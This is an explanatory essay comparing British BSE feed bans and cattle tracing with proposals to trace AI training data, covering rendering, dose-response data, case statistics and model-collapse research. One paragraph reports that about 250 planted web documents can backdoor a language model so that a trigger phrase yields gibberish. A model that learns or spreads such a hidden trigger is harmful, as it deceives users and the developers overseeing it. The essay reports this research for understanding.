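# Cattle and beef traceability after mad cow disease as a model for tracking AI training data

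## How BSE spread through cattle feed, and how training data reaches a model

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. It surfaced in Britain in the mid-1980s and spread mainly through feed that manufacturers made with the cooked-down remains of other cattle. People who ate infected beef could catch a fatal human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD). Britain and the European Union banned the feed, and later gave every cow an identity document and recorded its moves from birth to slaughter.

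An AI model's training corpus is all the text, images and other material that a developer trains it on. This material passes through many hands before it reaches the developer, and the records of where it came from are poor. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that the companies behind popular systems such as ChatGPT did not disclose even basic facts about their training data. Engineers looking for a remedy have borrowed from older industries. *Towards Traceability in Data Ecosystems using a Bill of Materials Model* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) treats data as moving along a supply chain and takes its vocabulary from factories and food. Cattle are a useful comparison because their food chain failed severely and was repaired long enough ago for the results to be judged.

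### Slaughter waste, rendering and feed

Well under half of a cow's weight becomes boneless meat for people. The rest, along with animals that had died on farms, went to rendering plants. Renderers minced this material, heated it to above 100 °C to boil off the water and melt the fat, and drew off the fat as tallow for soap and other products. They ground the remaining solids into meat and bone meal, a brown powder that is about half protein.

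Feed mills bought the powder because it was a cheap source of protein, and British dairy cows, bred for high milk yields, needed a lot of protein. The mills mixed a small proportion of it into pellets with cereals and other ingredients. Many of the farmers who bought the pellets did not know they contained animal remains. Dairy herds ate more of this feed than beef herds did, but that gave people who ate beef little protection, because most British beef came from animals from dairy herds.

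Rendering plants combined waste from many animals and farms, and mills then spread each delivery of meal over tonnes of feed for other farms, so nobody could trace a sack of pellets back to the animals in it.

BSE is caused by a prion, a misfolded form of a protein that cattle normally carry, mostly on their nerve cells. When a misfolded copy comes into contact with a normal one, the normal one misfolds too and can convert others. Clumps build up in the brain, nerve cells die, and the tissue fills with tiny holes, which is why the disease is called "spongiform". A sick cow staggers, loses weight, behaves oddly and usually dies within weeks or months.

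Cooking makes most contaminated food safe because heat kills bacteria and breaks up viruses. A prion is a tightly packed protein with no genes, and it can stay infectious at temperatures that kill almost any microbe. Fat in the rendering vat protects it further. Rendering therefore reduced the infectivity of the material without eliminating it. The EU later adopted 133 °C at three bars of pressure for 20 minutes as its standard for treating such waste, but even that does not reliably remove the infectivity from heavily infected tissue. Diluting the meal did not help much either, because a single milligram of infected brain was enough to infect a calf in later feeding experiments.

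The long incubation period hid the spread of BSE. Cattle usually take about five years to show signs after infection, and most beef animals are slaughtered well before that age. Most infected cattle therefore looked healthy when they died, and their brains and spinal cords went back to the renderer. A calf that ate contaminated pellets in 1981 would have fallen ill in about 1986. In the meantime, other farms would have kept buying from the same mill, and the calf's slaughtered herdmates would have gone into later lots of meal. The first sick cows that vets saw reflected feed sold about five years earlier. For the same reason, any government measure would take about five years to show fully in the number of cases.

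### Dates and toll

The main events ran as follows.

- **1985–86.** Vets saw the first cases in southern England, and government pathologists confirmed a new disease in 1986.
- **1988.** The government made BSE notifiable, so that farmers had to report suspected cases, and brought in the first feed ban.
- **May 1990.** Newspapers reported that a Siamese cat had caught the disease, the first sign outside a laboratory that it could cross between species through food. Ministers went on telling the public that beef was safe.
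- **20 March 1996.** The health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced a link between BSE and vCJD. A week later the EU banned exports of British beef, and kept the ban for ten years.
- **October 2000.** The BSE Inquiry (2000), which the government had announced in December 1997 and which sat under the judge Lord Phillips, published its report on the outbreak and the official response to it.

The Phillips inquiry rejected a popular theory that British renderers caused the epidemic by changing their methods and giving up a solvent treatment around 1980. The older methods had never fully destroyed agents like the one that causes BSE either. The source of the first infection is still unknown. *Classical BSE in Great Britain* (Alarcon, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists three possibilities: a rare spontaneous disease of cattle that meat and bone meal then amplified, the sheep disease scrapie, and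 a human prion disease. Investigators could work out how the disease was spreading without knowing where it came from.

In cattle, the same review counts 183,325 cases in the United Kingdom and records detections in 25 other countries. Annual cases peaked in 1992 at more than 37,000. These figures understate the number of infections, mainly because of the incubation period. An infected animal slaughtered at two years old would almost never have been counted. In Great Britain, 98.9% of confirmed cases of classical BSE, the feed-borne form, were found through passive surveillance, meaning that somebody noticed a sick animal and reported it. Large-scale testing of animals with no reported signs began only in 2001. Epidemiological models put the number infected at around a million or more. The government's response killed far more cattle than the disease did, with over four million slaughtered,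 most of them healthy.

The human form of BSE had killed 178 people in the UK by 10 February 2025, most recently in 2016 (National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit, 2025). Examination of the brain confirmed 123 of these cases, the other 55 were classed as probable, and no patient was still alive. France has the next largest total. Santé publique France (2026), in a table updated on 31 July 2026, lists 28 cases with a median age of 36. It notes only one patient who had visited Britain very regularly, so most of the others presumably caught the disease from beef eaten in France. All 28 had the same variant of the prion protein gene. Some researchers have warned that people with other variants may incubate the disease for decades, though a second wave has not appeared.

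BSE still occurs occasionally in cattle. The UK government's *Annual report to Parliament on the monitoring programme for transmissible spongiform encephalopathies* lists one classical and one atypical case in Great Britain in 2024, and two atypical cases in 2025. Atypical BSE is a separate form that seems to arise spontaneously, mostly in old animals. Another classical case followed in August 2026, in a Scottish beef cow.

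### Web pages, datasets and models

Most of the text in a large language model's corpus comes from web pages. Programs called crawlers visit the pages and save copies. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has given away its crawls for more than fifteen years, billions of pages at a time, and many developers start from its archives. The large AI companies also run their own crawlers.

Raw web crawls are full of menus, adverts, spam and duplicates. A typical filtering pipeline extracts the main text of each page, sorts pages by language, drops those that fail automatic quality tests and deletes repeats. Google built an early filtered dataset, C4, from a single month of Common Crawl in 2019. The German non-profit LAION also used Common Crawl to build LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image addresses with their captions. The list does not contain the images, so each developer has to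 download them and may get something different if a website has changed.

Developers add other material to the filtered web text. They buy licences from news publishers and other owners of archives, pay people to write sample questions and answers, and use synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. Some also train on their own users' conversations. Datasets are then bundled into larger ones. Longpre and colleagues describe collections made up of hundreds of earlier datasets, where the original information on sources is often neglected or lost because there is no standard place to keep it. Bundling is the closest step in the data chain to rendering, which physically destroyed the identity of each carcass. Unlike rendering, bundling could preserve a source label on every document, but compilers have not had to keep one.

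Next, the developer trains the model by passing the corpus through it in small batches. After each batch, the developer slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At this stage the identity of individual documents does disappear, for something like physical reasons. The finished model contains no list of documents. It can sometimes repeat passages word for word, but in general nobody can tell from the parameters which pages shaped a given answer. Developers then put the model into chatbots, coding tools and search engines, and other firms adapt it and build on it. Barclay and colleagues propose a scheme in which a trained model is the output of one stage and can be an input to others, so the chain continues past the model.

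In a comparison with the BSE epidemic, training data corresponds to the feed and the model to the cow. But the tracing system that Britain built afterwards follows cows, which both eat feed and become food. A proposal to "trace data like cattle" could therefore mean keeping a file on every document, as if each were an animal, or a file on every model that sets out what went into it. Files on models would take much less work to keep, but they would also be much less useful to someone who wants to know what happened to a particular photograph.

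### The harms that data records are meant to address

BSE was one hazard with one main route, but people who ask for training data records worry about several hazards. The oldest complaint is about copyright. Longpre and colleagues write that a developer may infringe by training a model on protected work, or the model's output may infringe by closely resembling that work. Novelists and *The New York Times* have sued over such uses. Longpre and colleagues sum up what creators want as compensation, control and credit, and creators cannot press for any of these without knowing whether their work was in the training data. Developers also frequently use the smaller datasets for later stages of training in ways that the licences do not permit.

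Researchers have also got language models to reproduce names, contact details and other private information from their training text. Some training material is illegal to possess. LAION-5B was among the most widely used image datasets until its publishers withdrew it after reports that it included thousands of images of child sexual abuse.

Deliberate contamination of training data is the closest parallel to BSE. An attacker can plant web pages in the hope that a crawler will collect them and a model will learn a hidden behaviour from them. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About the same number worked on a small model and on one trained on more than twenty times as much text, so dilution gave as little protection as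 it had in the feed mill. The behaviour also stays hidden until someone uses the phrase.

Only some of these harms can be detected without records. A laboratory can detect BSE in a dead cow's brain, and software can compare an image with a list of known illegal ones. But the same copyrighted article may be lawful in one corpus and unlawful in another, depending on a licence, and examining the text won't show which is which. Food economists call such properties credence attributes. Fair-trade status is an example, because coffee beans look and taste the same whatever the grower was paid.

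### Breadth, depth and precision

Traceability is the ability to use records to follow a thing back to its origins and forward to where it went. An international standard for quality management defines it as the ability to trace something's "history, application or location". That leaves a lot open, including whether the thing is a grain of wheat or a truckload. *Traceability in the U.S. Food Supply* (Golan, Krissoff and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, gives three measures for comparing traceability systems.

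Breadth is how much information the system records. Depth is how far back or forward it reaches. Precision is how closely it can pinpoint a particular item, which depends on the size of the unit it tracks and the error rate its users will accept. A system that tracks whole feedlots or grain silos is less precise than one that tracks single cows.

The report uses coffee to show how a traceability system's purpose determines its depth, or how far back its records go. To prove that coffee is decaffeinated, records need to go back only to processing. A fair-wage claim needs records from the harvest, and a claim that the plant was not genetically engineered needs them from the seed. For germs, records may have to go back only to the last "kill step", the point where cooking or irradiation made the food safe. The feed trade could treat rendering as a kill step because it was one for most infections.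 But it was not one for prions, so useful records would have had to go back past the renderer to the animals that were rendered.

Golan and colleagues also argue that complete traceability is impossible. They imagine a shopper who scans a packet of beef and learns the animal's birthplace, lineage, vaccinations and pasture, and whether it ate mammalian protein. The shopper would still know nothing about pest control in the barn or genetically engineered feed. Data is no different in this respect, and a system built for one harm may be nearly useless for the next. Applied to the hazards above, the three measures give roughly this:

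| Hazard | Breadth: what the record must hold | Depth: how far back it must go | Precision: the useful unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE | What an animal ate, and where it lived | The animals that went into the feed | One animal, one batch of feed |
| Copyright | Owner and licence terms | The original publication, behind any copies | One work |
| Personal data | Whom the material concerns, and the legal basis for using it | The place where the details first appeared | One person's details |
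| Illegal images | Web address and a digital fingerprint of the file | The site that hosted it | One image |
| Deliberate contamination | Who could edit the page, and when the crawler copied it | The moment of the crawl | One document |

Barclay and colleagues distinguish a manufacturer's bill of materials, which lists the types of component in a product, from its bill of lots, which lists the actual batches used in one particular item. "Web text, books and code" is a bill of materials with little detail. A bill of lots for a model would name the monthly crawl, the filter version and the date of each licensed delivery.

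They also separate tracing, which follows a product back to its origin, from tracking, which follows an input forward to everything made from it, and they warn that a system good at one may be bad at the other. The Scottish case of August 2026 is an example. The cow, a seven-year-old that had shown no signs of illness, died on 2 August, and routine testing of dead farm animals detected the infection. FarmingUK's *Investigators unable to trace source of Scottish BSE case* (2026) reports that officials identified 45 cattle born or reared alongside it and two of its offspring. They culled all 47, and every one tested negative. To find the source, the Animal and Plant Health Agency spent months examining feeding practices, premises and movement records. Its 54-page report, published on 4 December, concluded that the source "remains undetermined". One possibility, which the agency thought highly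 unlikely, was old feed left in a silo that the farm had removed in 2021. The national cattle database records births, movements and deaths, but not the contents of feed silos.

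## The feed bans and what ended the epidemic

Old feed in a disused silo was a plausible cause of the Scottish case because Britain fought BSE mainly by restricting feed. It introduced three feed bans, in 1988, 1990 and 1996, and each later ban closed a gap left by the one before. Cattle passports became compulsory only on 1 July 1996, and the Cattle Tracing System, the British database of births, movements and deaths, opened in September 1998. By then annual cases had been falling for years.

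### Ruminant protein, July 1988

Government vets had questioned farmers whose cows fell ill and had ruled out drugs, farm chemicals and simple inheritance. The herds had all eaten manufactured feed. On 18 July 1988 it became illegal to feed protein from ruminants (cud-chewing animals such as cattle and sheep) to other ruminants. Ministers at first intended the ban to last only until the end of the year.

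Farmers could still feed the meal to pigs and poultry, so renderers kept making it from the same carcasses and feed mills kept buying it. Firms could also export it, and British sales to the rest of the European Community roughly doubled in 1989.

The government had given the trade about five weeks to use up its stocks. The Phillips inquiry found that some firms went on selling the old feed after the deadline. Farmers also had bags of it in their barns. Cross-contamination was a bigger problem and lasted long after the old stock had gone. Many mills made cattle, pig and poultry feed on the same equipment. When a mill switched from a poultry ration to a cattle ration, leftovers of the earlier mix in the mixers, conveyors and storage bins ended up in the cattle pellets. Lorries carried residues in the same way, and on mixed farms cattle sometimes got at feed meant for the hens.

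The geography of the disease changed in a way that fits this explanation. Before the ban, BSE was concentrated in the south of England. Among cattle born after the ban, it became relatively more common in the north and east, where most of the pigs and poultry were. *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2017), a review by a European Food Safety Authority panel, describes French research in which cattle were at higher risk if their farm also bought poultry feed. German and Swiss researchers reached similar conclusions.

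### Offal, September 1990

In September 1990 government scientists reported that a pig had developed a spongiform brain disease after they injected it with brain from infected cattle. On 25 September the government banned "specified bovine offal" from the feed of all animals. The term covered the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle more than six months old, the tissues that scientists thought most likely to be infectious. The government had banned them from human food in November 1989.

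The rest of the carcass could still go into pig and poultry feed. This was a reasonable compromise in principle, because any of that meal that got into cattle feed at the mill would be much less infectious than before. But it depended on slaughterhouse workers removing every spinal cord and keeping the offal apart from other waste all the way to the renderer. Inspectors could not tell by looking whether a skip of minced grey tissue contained spinal cord. Slaughterhouses did not have to stain the offal with blue dye until 1995, and that year government vets making unannounced visits still found carcasses with pieces of cord attached.

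### All mammalian meal, August 1996

Nine days after Stephen Dorrell's statement in March 1996, the government banned mammalian meat and bone meal from the feed of all farm animals, including horses and farmed fish. Over the summer it collected leftover stocks from farms and mills. From 1 August it was an offence to keep the meal on premises where people made, stored or used livestock feed.

The possession rule changed what an inspector had to prove. Under the 1988 ban, a feed mill could legally hold meat and bone meal, and the law was broken only when some of it reached a cow. After August 1996, holding the meal was itself a breach, whatever the miller intended to do with it. The rule also meant that no meal was left in the mill to contaminate the cattle line. Officials treat the summer of 1996 as the start of an effective ban. When a cow born in May 1996 was found to have BSE, Hansard (2001),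 the official record of Parliament, records that it was born before the ban "is considered to have been fully effective".

### How much infected brain a calf has to eat

The people who wrote the 1988 ban did not think traces would matter. They had no data on this, and the experiments that supplied it took two decades. Konold, Arnold and colleagues (2012) give the final results in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy*. Government scientists fed calves measured amounts of brainstem from cattle sick with BSE, then watched them for up to twelve years. They examined the brain of every animal that died.

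| Brainstem eaten | Calves that developed BSE | Months until definite signs or death |
|---|---|---|
| 300 g, over three days | 10 of 10 | 33–45 |
| 100 g | 10 of 10 | 31–60 |
| 10 g | 7 of 9 | 41–72 |
| 1 g | 10 of 15 | 45–73 |
| 100 mg | 8 of 15 | 53–127 |
| 10 mg | 2 of 15 | 56 and 109 |
| 1 mg | 1 of 15 | 68 |

The team fitted a curve to these results. If *d* is the logarithm (base 10) of the dose, in units of infectivity to mice, the probability that a calf becomes infected is

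*p* = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where *x* = −3.01 + 1.12*d*.

One gram of this brainstem contained about 3,200 units, so *d* was 3.5 and *p* was about 71%. The probability is one half when *d* is about 2.7, or 0.15 g of brainstem (95% confidence interval 0.03 g to 0.79 g). Field cases took about as long to appear as cases in calves that had eaten between 100 mg and 1 g, so a typical infected cow in the epidemic may have swallowed the equivalent of less than a gram.

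The curve has no threshold below which a dose is safe, and this matters as much as its halfway point. At 1 mg the formula still gives a probability of infection of about 8%. If one calf eats a gram of infected brainstem, the expected number of infections is 0.71. If a mill instead blends that gram evenly into feed for a thousand calves, each eats 1 mg and the expected number is about 80. The figure of 80 is only illustrative, because the low end of the curve rests on a single sick calf out of fifteen and rendering would have weakened the material first. But over this range, the curve implies that mixing a contaminant more thoroughly makes more animals sick, the reverse of what millers would have assumed about an ordinary poison.

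Konold and colleagues argue that because a single exposure of less than a gram can infect an animal, residues on shared mill equipment were enough to undermine the 1988 ban. Low doses could also explain why only a few animals in an affected herd usually fell ill, although all had eaten from the same deliveries. Ricci and colleagues suggest instead that some further factor may have made certain animals more susceptible. If so, it was not an obvious genetic one, because the calves' versions of the prion protein gene made no detectable difference to the outcome. However, the experiment used so few animals that it could have missed a modest effect.

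### The European Union and North America

The EU later went through a similar sequence. In June 1994 it banned protein from mammals in ruminant feed. From 1 January 2001, after a run of cases in countries that had believed themselves free of BSE, it banned processed animal protein in the feed of all farmed animals, with a few exceptions such as fishmeal for pigs and poultry.

This "total" ban made feed tests easier to interpret. Laboratories normally checked feed by looking for bone fragments and muscle fibres under a microscope, which generally cannot distinguish cow bone from pig bone. While pig bone was legal in poultry feed, a bone fragment found there could be legal or illegal. Once nearly all land-animal protein was banned, any bone fragment was evidence of a breach.

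The EU has relaxed the ban since then, mostly because better tests became available. In 2013 it allowed fish farms to use protein from pigs and poultry, after laboratories had validated a DNA test for ruminant material. It allowed insect protein for farmed fish in 2017. In 2021 it let poultry eat pig protein and pigs eat poultry protein, but kept its rules against feeding a species to itself. Before the 2021 change, the European Food Safety Authority recalculated the risk to cattle in its *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk*, which draws on the same calf-feeding experiments. The change did not automatically apply in Great Britain, which had left the EU. Both the EU and Great Britain still ban feeding meat and bone meal to cattle.

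The United States adopted much narrower feed bans. In August 1997 the Food and Drug Administration banned most mammalian protein from ruminant feed, but exempted blood products, gelatin, milk, restaurant plate waste and material purely from pigs or horses. Cattle remains could still be fed to pigs and poultry if the label warned against feeding the product to ruminants and the mill kept its lines separate or cleaned them. Since 2009 the riskiest tissues of older cattle have been illegal in all animal feed. The country has found only a handful of cases, and the only classical one was in a cow imported from Canada. That does not prove that a partial ban is enough, because very little infection had got into American cattle before the ban.

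More infection got into Canada's cattle. Canada's partial ban also dated from 1997, and by the middle of 2007 the country had found ten cases. In July of that year it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and similar tissues from all animal feed, pet food and fertiliser. Canadian officials expected this to eliminate BSE in about ten years, rather than the several decades it would have taken under the old rules. Canada found several more cases over the following years. The latest classical case was found in 2015, in a cow born in 2009.

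### Cases by year, and by year of birth

Charts of the epidemic usually count cases by year of diagnosis. Those cases peaked in 1992, four years after the first feed ban and four years before cattle passports. On its own, this timing is weak evidence about what caused the decline, because the disease has a five-year incubation period. Epidemiologists therefore sort cases by the animal's year of birth, which roughly indicates when it was exposed, since most infected cattle caught the disease as calves.

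The table shows both for Great Britain, with diagnoses rounded to the nearest hundred. The birth years come from Hansard and cover cases that vets had confirmed by 26 March 2001.

| Year | Cases diagnosed that year | Cases in cattle born that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 400 | 36,876 |
| 1988 | 2,500 | 22,192 |
| 1989 | 7,100 | 12,652 |
| 1990 | 14,200 | 5,647 |
| 1991 | 25,000 | 4,591 |
| 1992 | 36,700 | 3,201 |
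| 1993 | 34,400 | 2,454 |
| 1994 | 23,900 | 1,351 |
| 1995 | 14,300 | 379 |
| 1996 | 8,000 | 5 |

The birth-year column peaks with calves born in 1987, which were between six and eighteen months old when the first ban took effect. Calves born in 1990 account for 85% fewer cases than those born in 1987. Infections had been falling for about four years when diagnoses peaked, but nobody could have seen this in the figures available then. Diagnoses later fell to about 1,000 in 2002 and 11 in 2010.

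The table also roughly shows the effect of each ban. From 1987 to 1990 the number fell by between 40% and 55% with each birth year. This was the effect of the 1988 ban and of the government's decision that August to start slaughtering cattle with signs of BSE and destroying the carcasses, which kept the most infectious animals from going to the renderer. Between 1990 and 1991 the fall was only 19%, and in the next two years it was 30% and 23%. Calves born in 1991 don't show the clear benefit we would expect if the offal ban of September 1990 had worked as intended. This fits the evidence of poor compliance in slaughterhouses, though without the ban infections might have stopped falling altogether.

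Even so, leaks in the 1988 ban allowed many more infections. Cattle born in 1989 or later account for 30,280 cases, more than a fifth of all cases with a known birth year. *The emergence of bovine spongiform encephalopathy and related diseases* (1998) estimates that about two-thirds of dairy herds in the United Kingdom had had at least one case.

The last rows undercount infected cattle. Cattle born in 1995 were at most six years old in March 2001, and some infected ones had yet to fall ill. The government had also begun removing older cattle from the food supply and culling certain high-risk animals, so some cattle died before they could show signs. Neither problem much affects the figures for 1990 and before.

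A further 43,322 cases, nearly a quarter of the total, have no recorded birth year. They would move the peak only if they were bunched in one or two years, which is unlikely. The birth years are missing because farmers did not have to hold a document with the date of birth until cattle passports became compulsory. For animals born after July 1996, tracing gave epidemiologists a reliable birth date to compare with the date of a ban, but it did not reduce infections among calves born in 1990.

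### Models of infection

Case counts by birth year depend not only on how many cattle were infected, but also on how many lived long enough to fall ill and how hard vets looked for the disease. Statistical models try to allow for this. One method, back-calculation, estimates the number of infections in each earlier year from the number of cases, the distribution of incubation periods and the ages at which farmers slaughter cattle. Estimates of a million or more infected British cattle come from calculations of this kind.

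Another method estimates separate effects for an animal's age, its birth group and the period in which it was tested. *Time trends in exposure of cattle to bovine spongiform encephalopathy* applies it to test results from France and Italy. Both countries restricted meat and bone meal, kept high-risk tissues out of it and set heat standards for rendering, but France took each step earlier. The birth group had a strong effect in both countries, as expected if the measures reduced calves' exposure. Because the testing year is the birth year plus the age, the method cannot fully separate the three effects without an extra assumption. Governments also adopted several measures close together, so the model gives little information about how much each one contributed.

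*Analysis of German BSE Surveillance Data* corrects for infected animals that tests missed because prions had not yet built up in their brains. It estimates low levels of infection in German cattle born from 2001 onwards, which is consistent with the EU feed ban of January 2001. But it is hard to separate the effects of the ban from those of tracing in Germany, because the national cattle database had opened in autumn 1999, just over a year before the ban. Britain allows a much better comparison because it introduced its first feed ban eight years before its cattle passports.

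Ricci and colleagues review work by government epidemiologists, who found that British cattle born after 31 July 1996 had about one-thousandth the infection risk of cattle born earlier. The risk kept falling exponentially with each birth year. The 1996 feed ban doesn't account for all of that difference, because the earlier group includes calves born in 1987, and infections had already dropped steeply by 1995.

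The number of cases in cattle born after the last ban is a better indication of what that ban added. By the end of 2008 vets had found 164 cases in British cattle born since July 1996. This is fewer than half the 379 already found by March 2001 among calves born in 1995 alone, even though large-scale testing from 2001 was turning up infected animals that earlier surveillance would have missed. The 1988 ban therefore prevented the most infections, and the 1996 ban prevented most of those that remained. The bans ended the epidemic. Cattle passports do not keep prions out of feed, and they came too late to have caused the fall in infections.

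### Cattle born after the total bans

Cases continued even after no legal source of infection was left. Ricci and colleagues examined 60 cases in cattle born after the EU-wide ban came into force, spread across eleven countries, with nearly half the cases in the United Kingdom. Finding them took 97 million tests, about 1.6 million per case.

The panel considered infection from the mother, contaminated ground, veterinary products, inherited disease and spontaneous disease. It judged contaminated feed the most likely source, though it could not establish the source for any individual animal. National investigators had ruled out feed in only one of the 60 cases, a British one, and the panel thought even that uncertain. Cows fell ill several years after eating the suspect feed, so farmers were relying on memory. Cattle had passports by this time, but there was no equivalent record for their feed,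 and the panel complained of a "general paucity of documented objective evidence" on farms.

The 164 British cases came from 149 herds, and 26 of the animals belonged to herds with more than one case, far more than chance would produce. Dairy herds made up only 31% of herds but had 72% of the cases, and dairy cows had also been the worst affected during the main epidemic. Most of the mothers had lived for more than a year after the birth, and none had been a reported case. All this points to feed, and the epidemiologists who did the work thought imported ingredients were a plausible source.

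A comparison of the same 164 cases with 499 healthy controls supports them in part. Cattle on rations that farmers had mixed themselves, alone or with bought feed, had about two and a half times the odds of infection. Farmers who bought ingredients separately may have been less sure where they came from. But the odds were lower on farms that had had BSE before 1996. This counts against another common explanation, that traces of old feed survived in bins and silos, because farms with a history of BSE should have had the most contaminated bins. However, farmers who had already lost cows may have cleaned their bins more carefully.

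Some investigations of individual cases still point to old feed left in storage. In 2021 BSE killed a cow in Somerset, on a farm where all the earlier cases had been in cattle born before August 1996. The *Report on the epidemiological investigation of a single BSE case in Somerset* identifies old feed, in a silo the farm had used since the early 1980s, as the most likely source. Each explanation is probably right for some of the animals.

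Cases are now very rare. The UK government tested 191,186 cattle in Great Britain over 2024 and 2025 and found one classical case, in a cow born about twenty years after the 1996 ban. Officials said such cases were expected at the tail of the epidemic. In 2025 the World Organisation for Animal Health put England and Wales, and Scotland, in its safest category, "negligible risk", according to the Royal Veterinary College's *Epidemiological Evidence from APHA Underpins WOAH’s BSE Negligible Risk Status classification*.

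### Shared lines and missing tests

A ban on an input can work without anyone tracing animals. In 1988 officials didn't know which calves had eaten contaminated pellets, but they didn't need to, because the rule applied to renderers, mills and farmers before the feed reached cattle. It was easier to intervene at mills than with individual cows because there were far fewer mills.

The early bans were weak in the mills and slaughterhouses. The same powder went through the same production line for legal and illegal uses, and an official could not tell from a sample which use it was for. British laboratories had no good test for ruminant protein in feed until the mid-1990s. Even the later tests detect animal material rather than prions, and enough contamination to matter to a calf is easy to miss when scattered through thousands of tonnes. Ricci and colleagues conclude that EU feed testing, even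 with many samples and sensitive methods, has a limited chance of catching low levels of contamination. Britain avoided this problem by banning such a broad category that inspectors seldom had to tell permitted sacks from forbidden ones, but pig and poultry farmers lost a feed that had probably done their animals no harm.

A developer that wants to keep some kind of text out of a training corpus likewise needs either a test that recognises that text or a processing line that the text never enters.

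## Model output as training material, compared with recycled feed

Synthetic data, the output of earlier AI models, is the training material that most resembles meat and bone meal. Crawlers collect it from the web along with everything else, often with no sign of its origin, and developers also generate it on purpose. In 2023 a group at Rice University in Texas named a failure of AI models after mad cow disease because of this resemblance.

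### Model Autophagy Disorder

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained chains of image generators. The first generator in each chain learned from real pictures, and each later one was trained from scratch on a dataset that included its predecessors' output. The group called the resulting decline Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), after "autophagy", which means self-eating. In the Rice University press release *Breaking MAD*, the group's head, Richard Baraniuk, says he finds this name more apt than "model collapse", the term other researchers were using.

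In the harshest version of the experiment, each new generator was trained only on its predecessor's pictures. The researchers tried this with a face generator whose first version was trained on 70,000 photographs. Faint cross-hatching in the early faces became more prominent with each generation, and the damage was obvious by the fifth. A generator of handwritten digits produced illegible scrawls by the tenth. People usually keep only the best-looking outputs, so the researchers also ran chains that favored typical, good-looking pictures. Quality held up better in those chains, but variety disappeared faster.

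Keeping the original photographs in every generation's dataset slowed the decline, but adding enough new real pictures each time stopped it. Quality then settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and synthetic pictures, regardless of how good the first generator was. In simulations with simple statistical models, a modest amount of synthetic data helped because it carried information from the real data used to train earlier generations. Larger amounts did harm, and this happened at a smaller proportion of synthetic data when the supply of real data was larger.

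Training a model on its own output resembles feeding cattle remains back to cattle, but the model can decline without any contaminant. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that if a researcher fits a bell curve to a finite sample, draws a new sample from that curve and keeps repeating the process, the curve's width eventually shrinks to nothing while its centre wanders. This happens only because every finite sample misses something. Recycling cattle remains was harmless, as far as anyone knows, until a prion got into the loop, and each later round of recycling multiplied it.

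### Model collapse in language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported a similar decline in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), which made the idea famous. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They measured its perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text. Fine-tuning on real text lowered the score from 115 to 34.

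The team then had the model continue passages from its training set, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Models trained without any of the original text lost between 20 and 28 points, while those trained with a random tenth of it in every generation lost only a little. Given a test passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

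Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one passage out of 10,000 and a model generates 5,000 passages to train its successor, the fact is more likely than not to be missing from them, in which case the successor cannot recover it. Shumailov and colleagues note that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. They also note that it was unclear how to track model-generated text at scale, and suggest that the companies that build and deploy models share the information needed to identify it, which amounts to a proposal to trace one ingredient of training data.

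### Replacing real data or adding to it

In all the worst results, synthetic data had replaced the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data and add the new. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers added each generation's stories to the existing ones, the models stayed as good or improved slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic.

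The result was slightly less clear for images. A face generator trained on accumulated data slowly got worse, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

Their mathematical argument uses a very simple model, a linear formula that predicts a number from *d* inputs. Every generation supplies *T* data points, and random noise with variance σ² blurs each one. If each generation's data replace the last, the error of the *n*th model is

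error = *n* × σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

If the data accumulate, the factor *n* becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*². That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

For example, with ten inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 111 data points per generation, the first model's error is 10/100, or 0.1. The middle column below covers a case in between, where developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time.

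| Generation | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

Accumulation limits error because each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the fitted formula a tenth as much as it would if the formula were fitted to that batch alone, and adds a hundredth of the squared error.

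However, the model learns nothing from the synthetic batches. Ten batches of real data (1,110 points) would give an error of about 0.009, roughly one-seventeenth of the 0.155 in the table. In this example, a developer who fills up a dataset with model output avoids disaster but gets almost none of the benefit of more data.

Whether the last column counts as "collapse" depends on the definition. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error is collapse, so a rise from 0.100 to 0.163 qualifies, but it doesn't under another, which requires the error to grow without limit. They show that the differing definitions have caused confusion. In one of the Rice experiments, the error of a face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The Rice group called that collapse, while Gerstgrasser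 and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse.

Schaeffer worked on both critical papers, so they are not independent. Still, it is hard to dispute their main point that AI companies keep their real data between models, while the most dramatic experiments are based on the assumption that they delete it. Schaeffer and colleagues do take the loss of rare material seriously.

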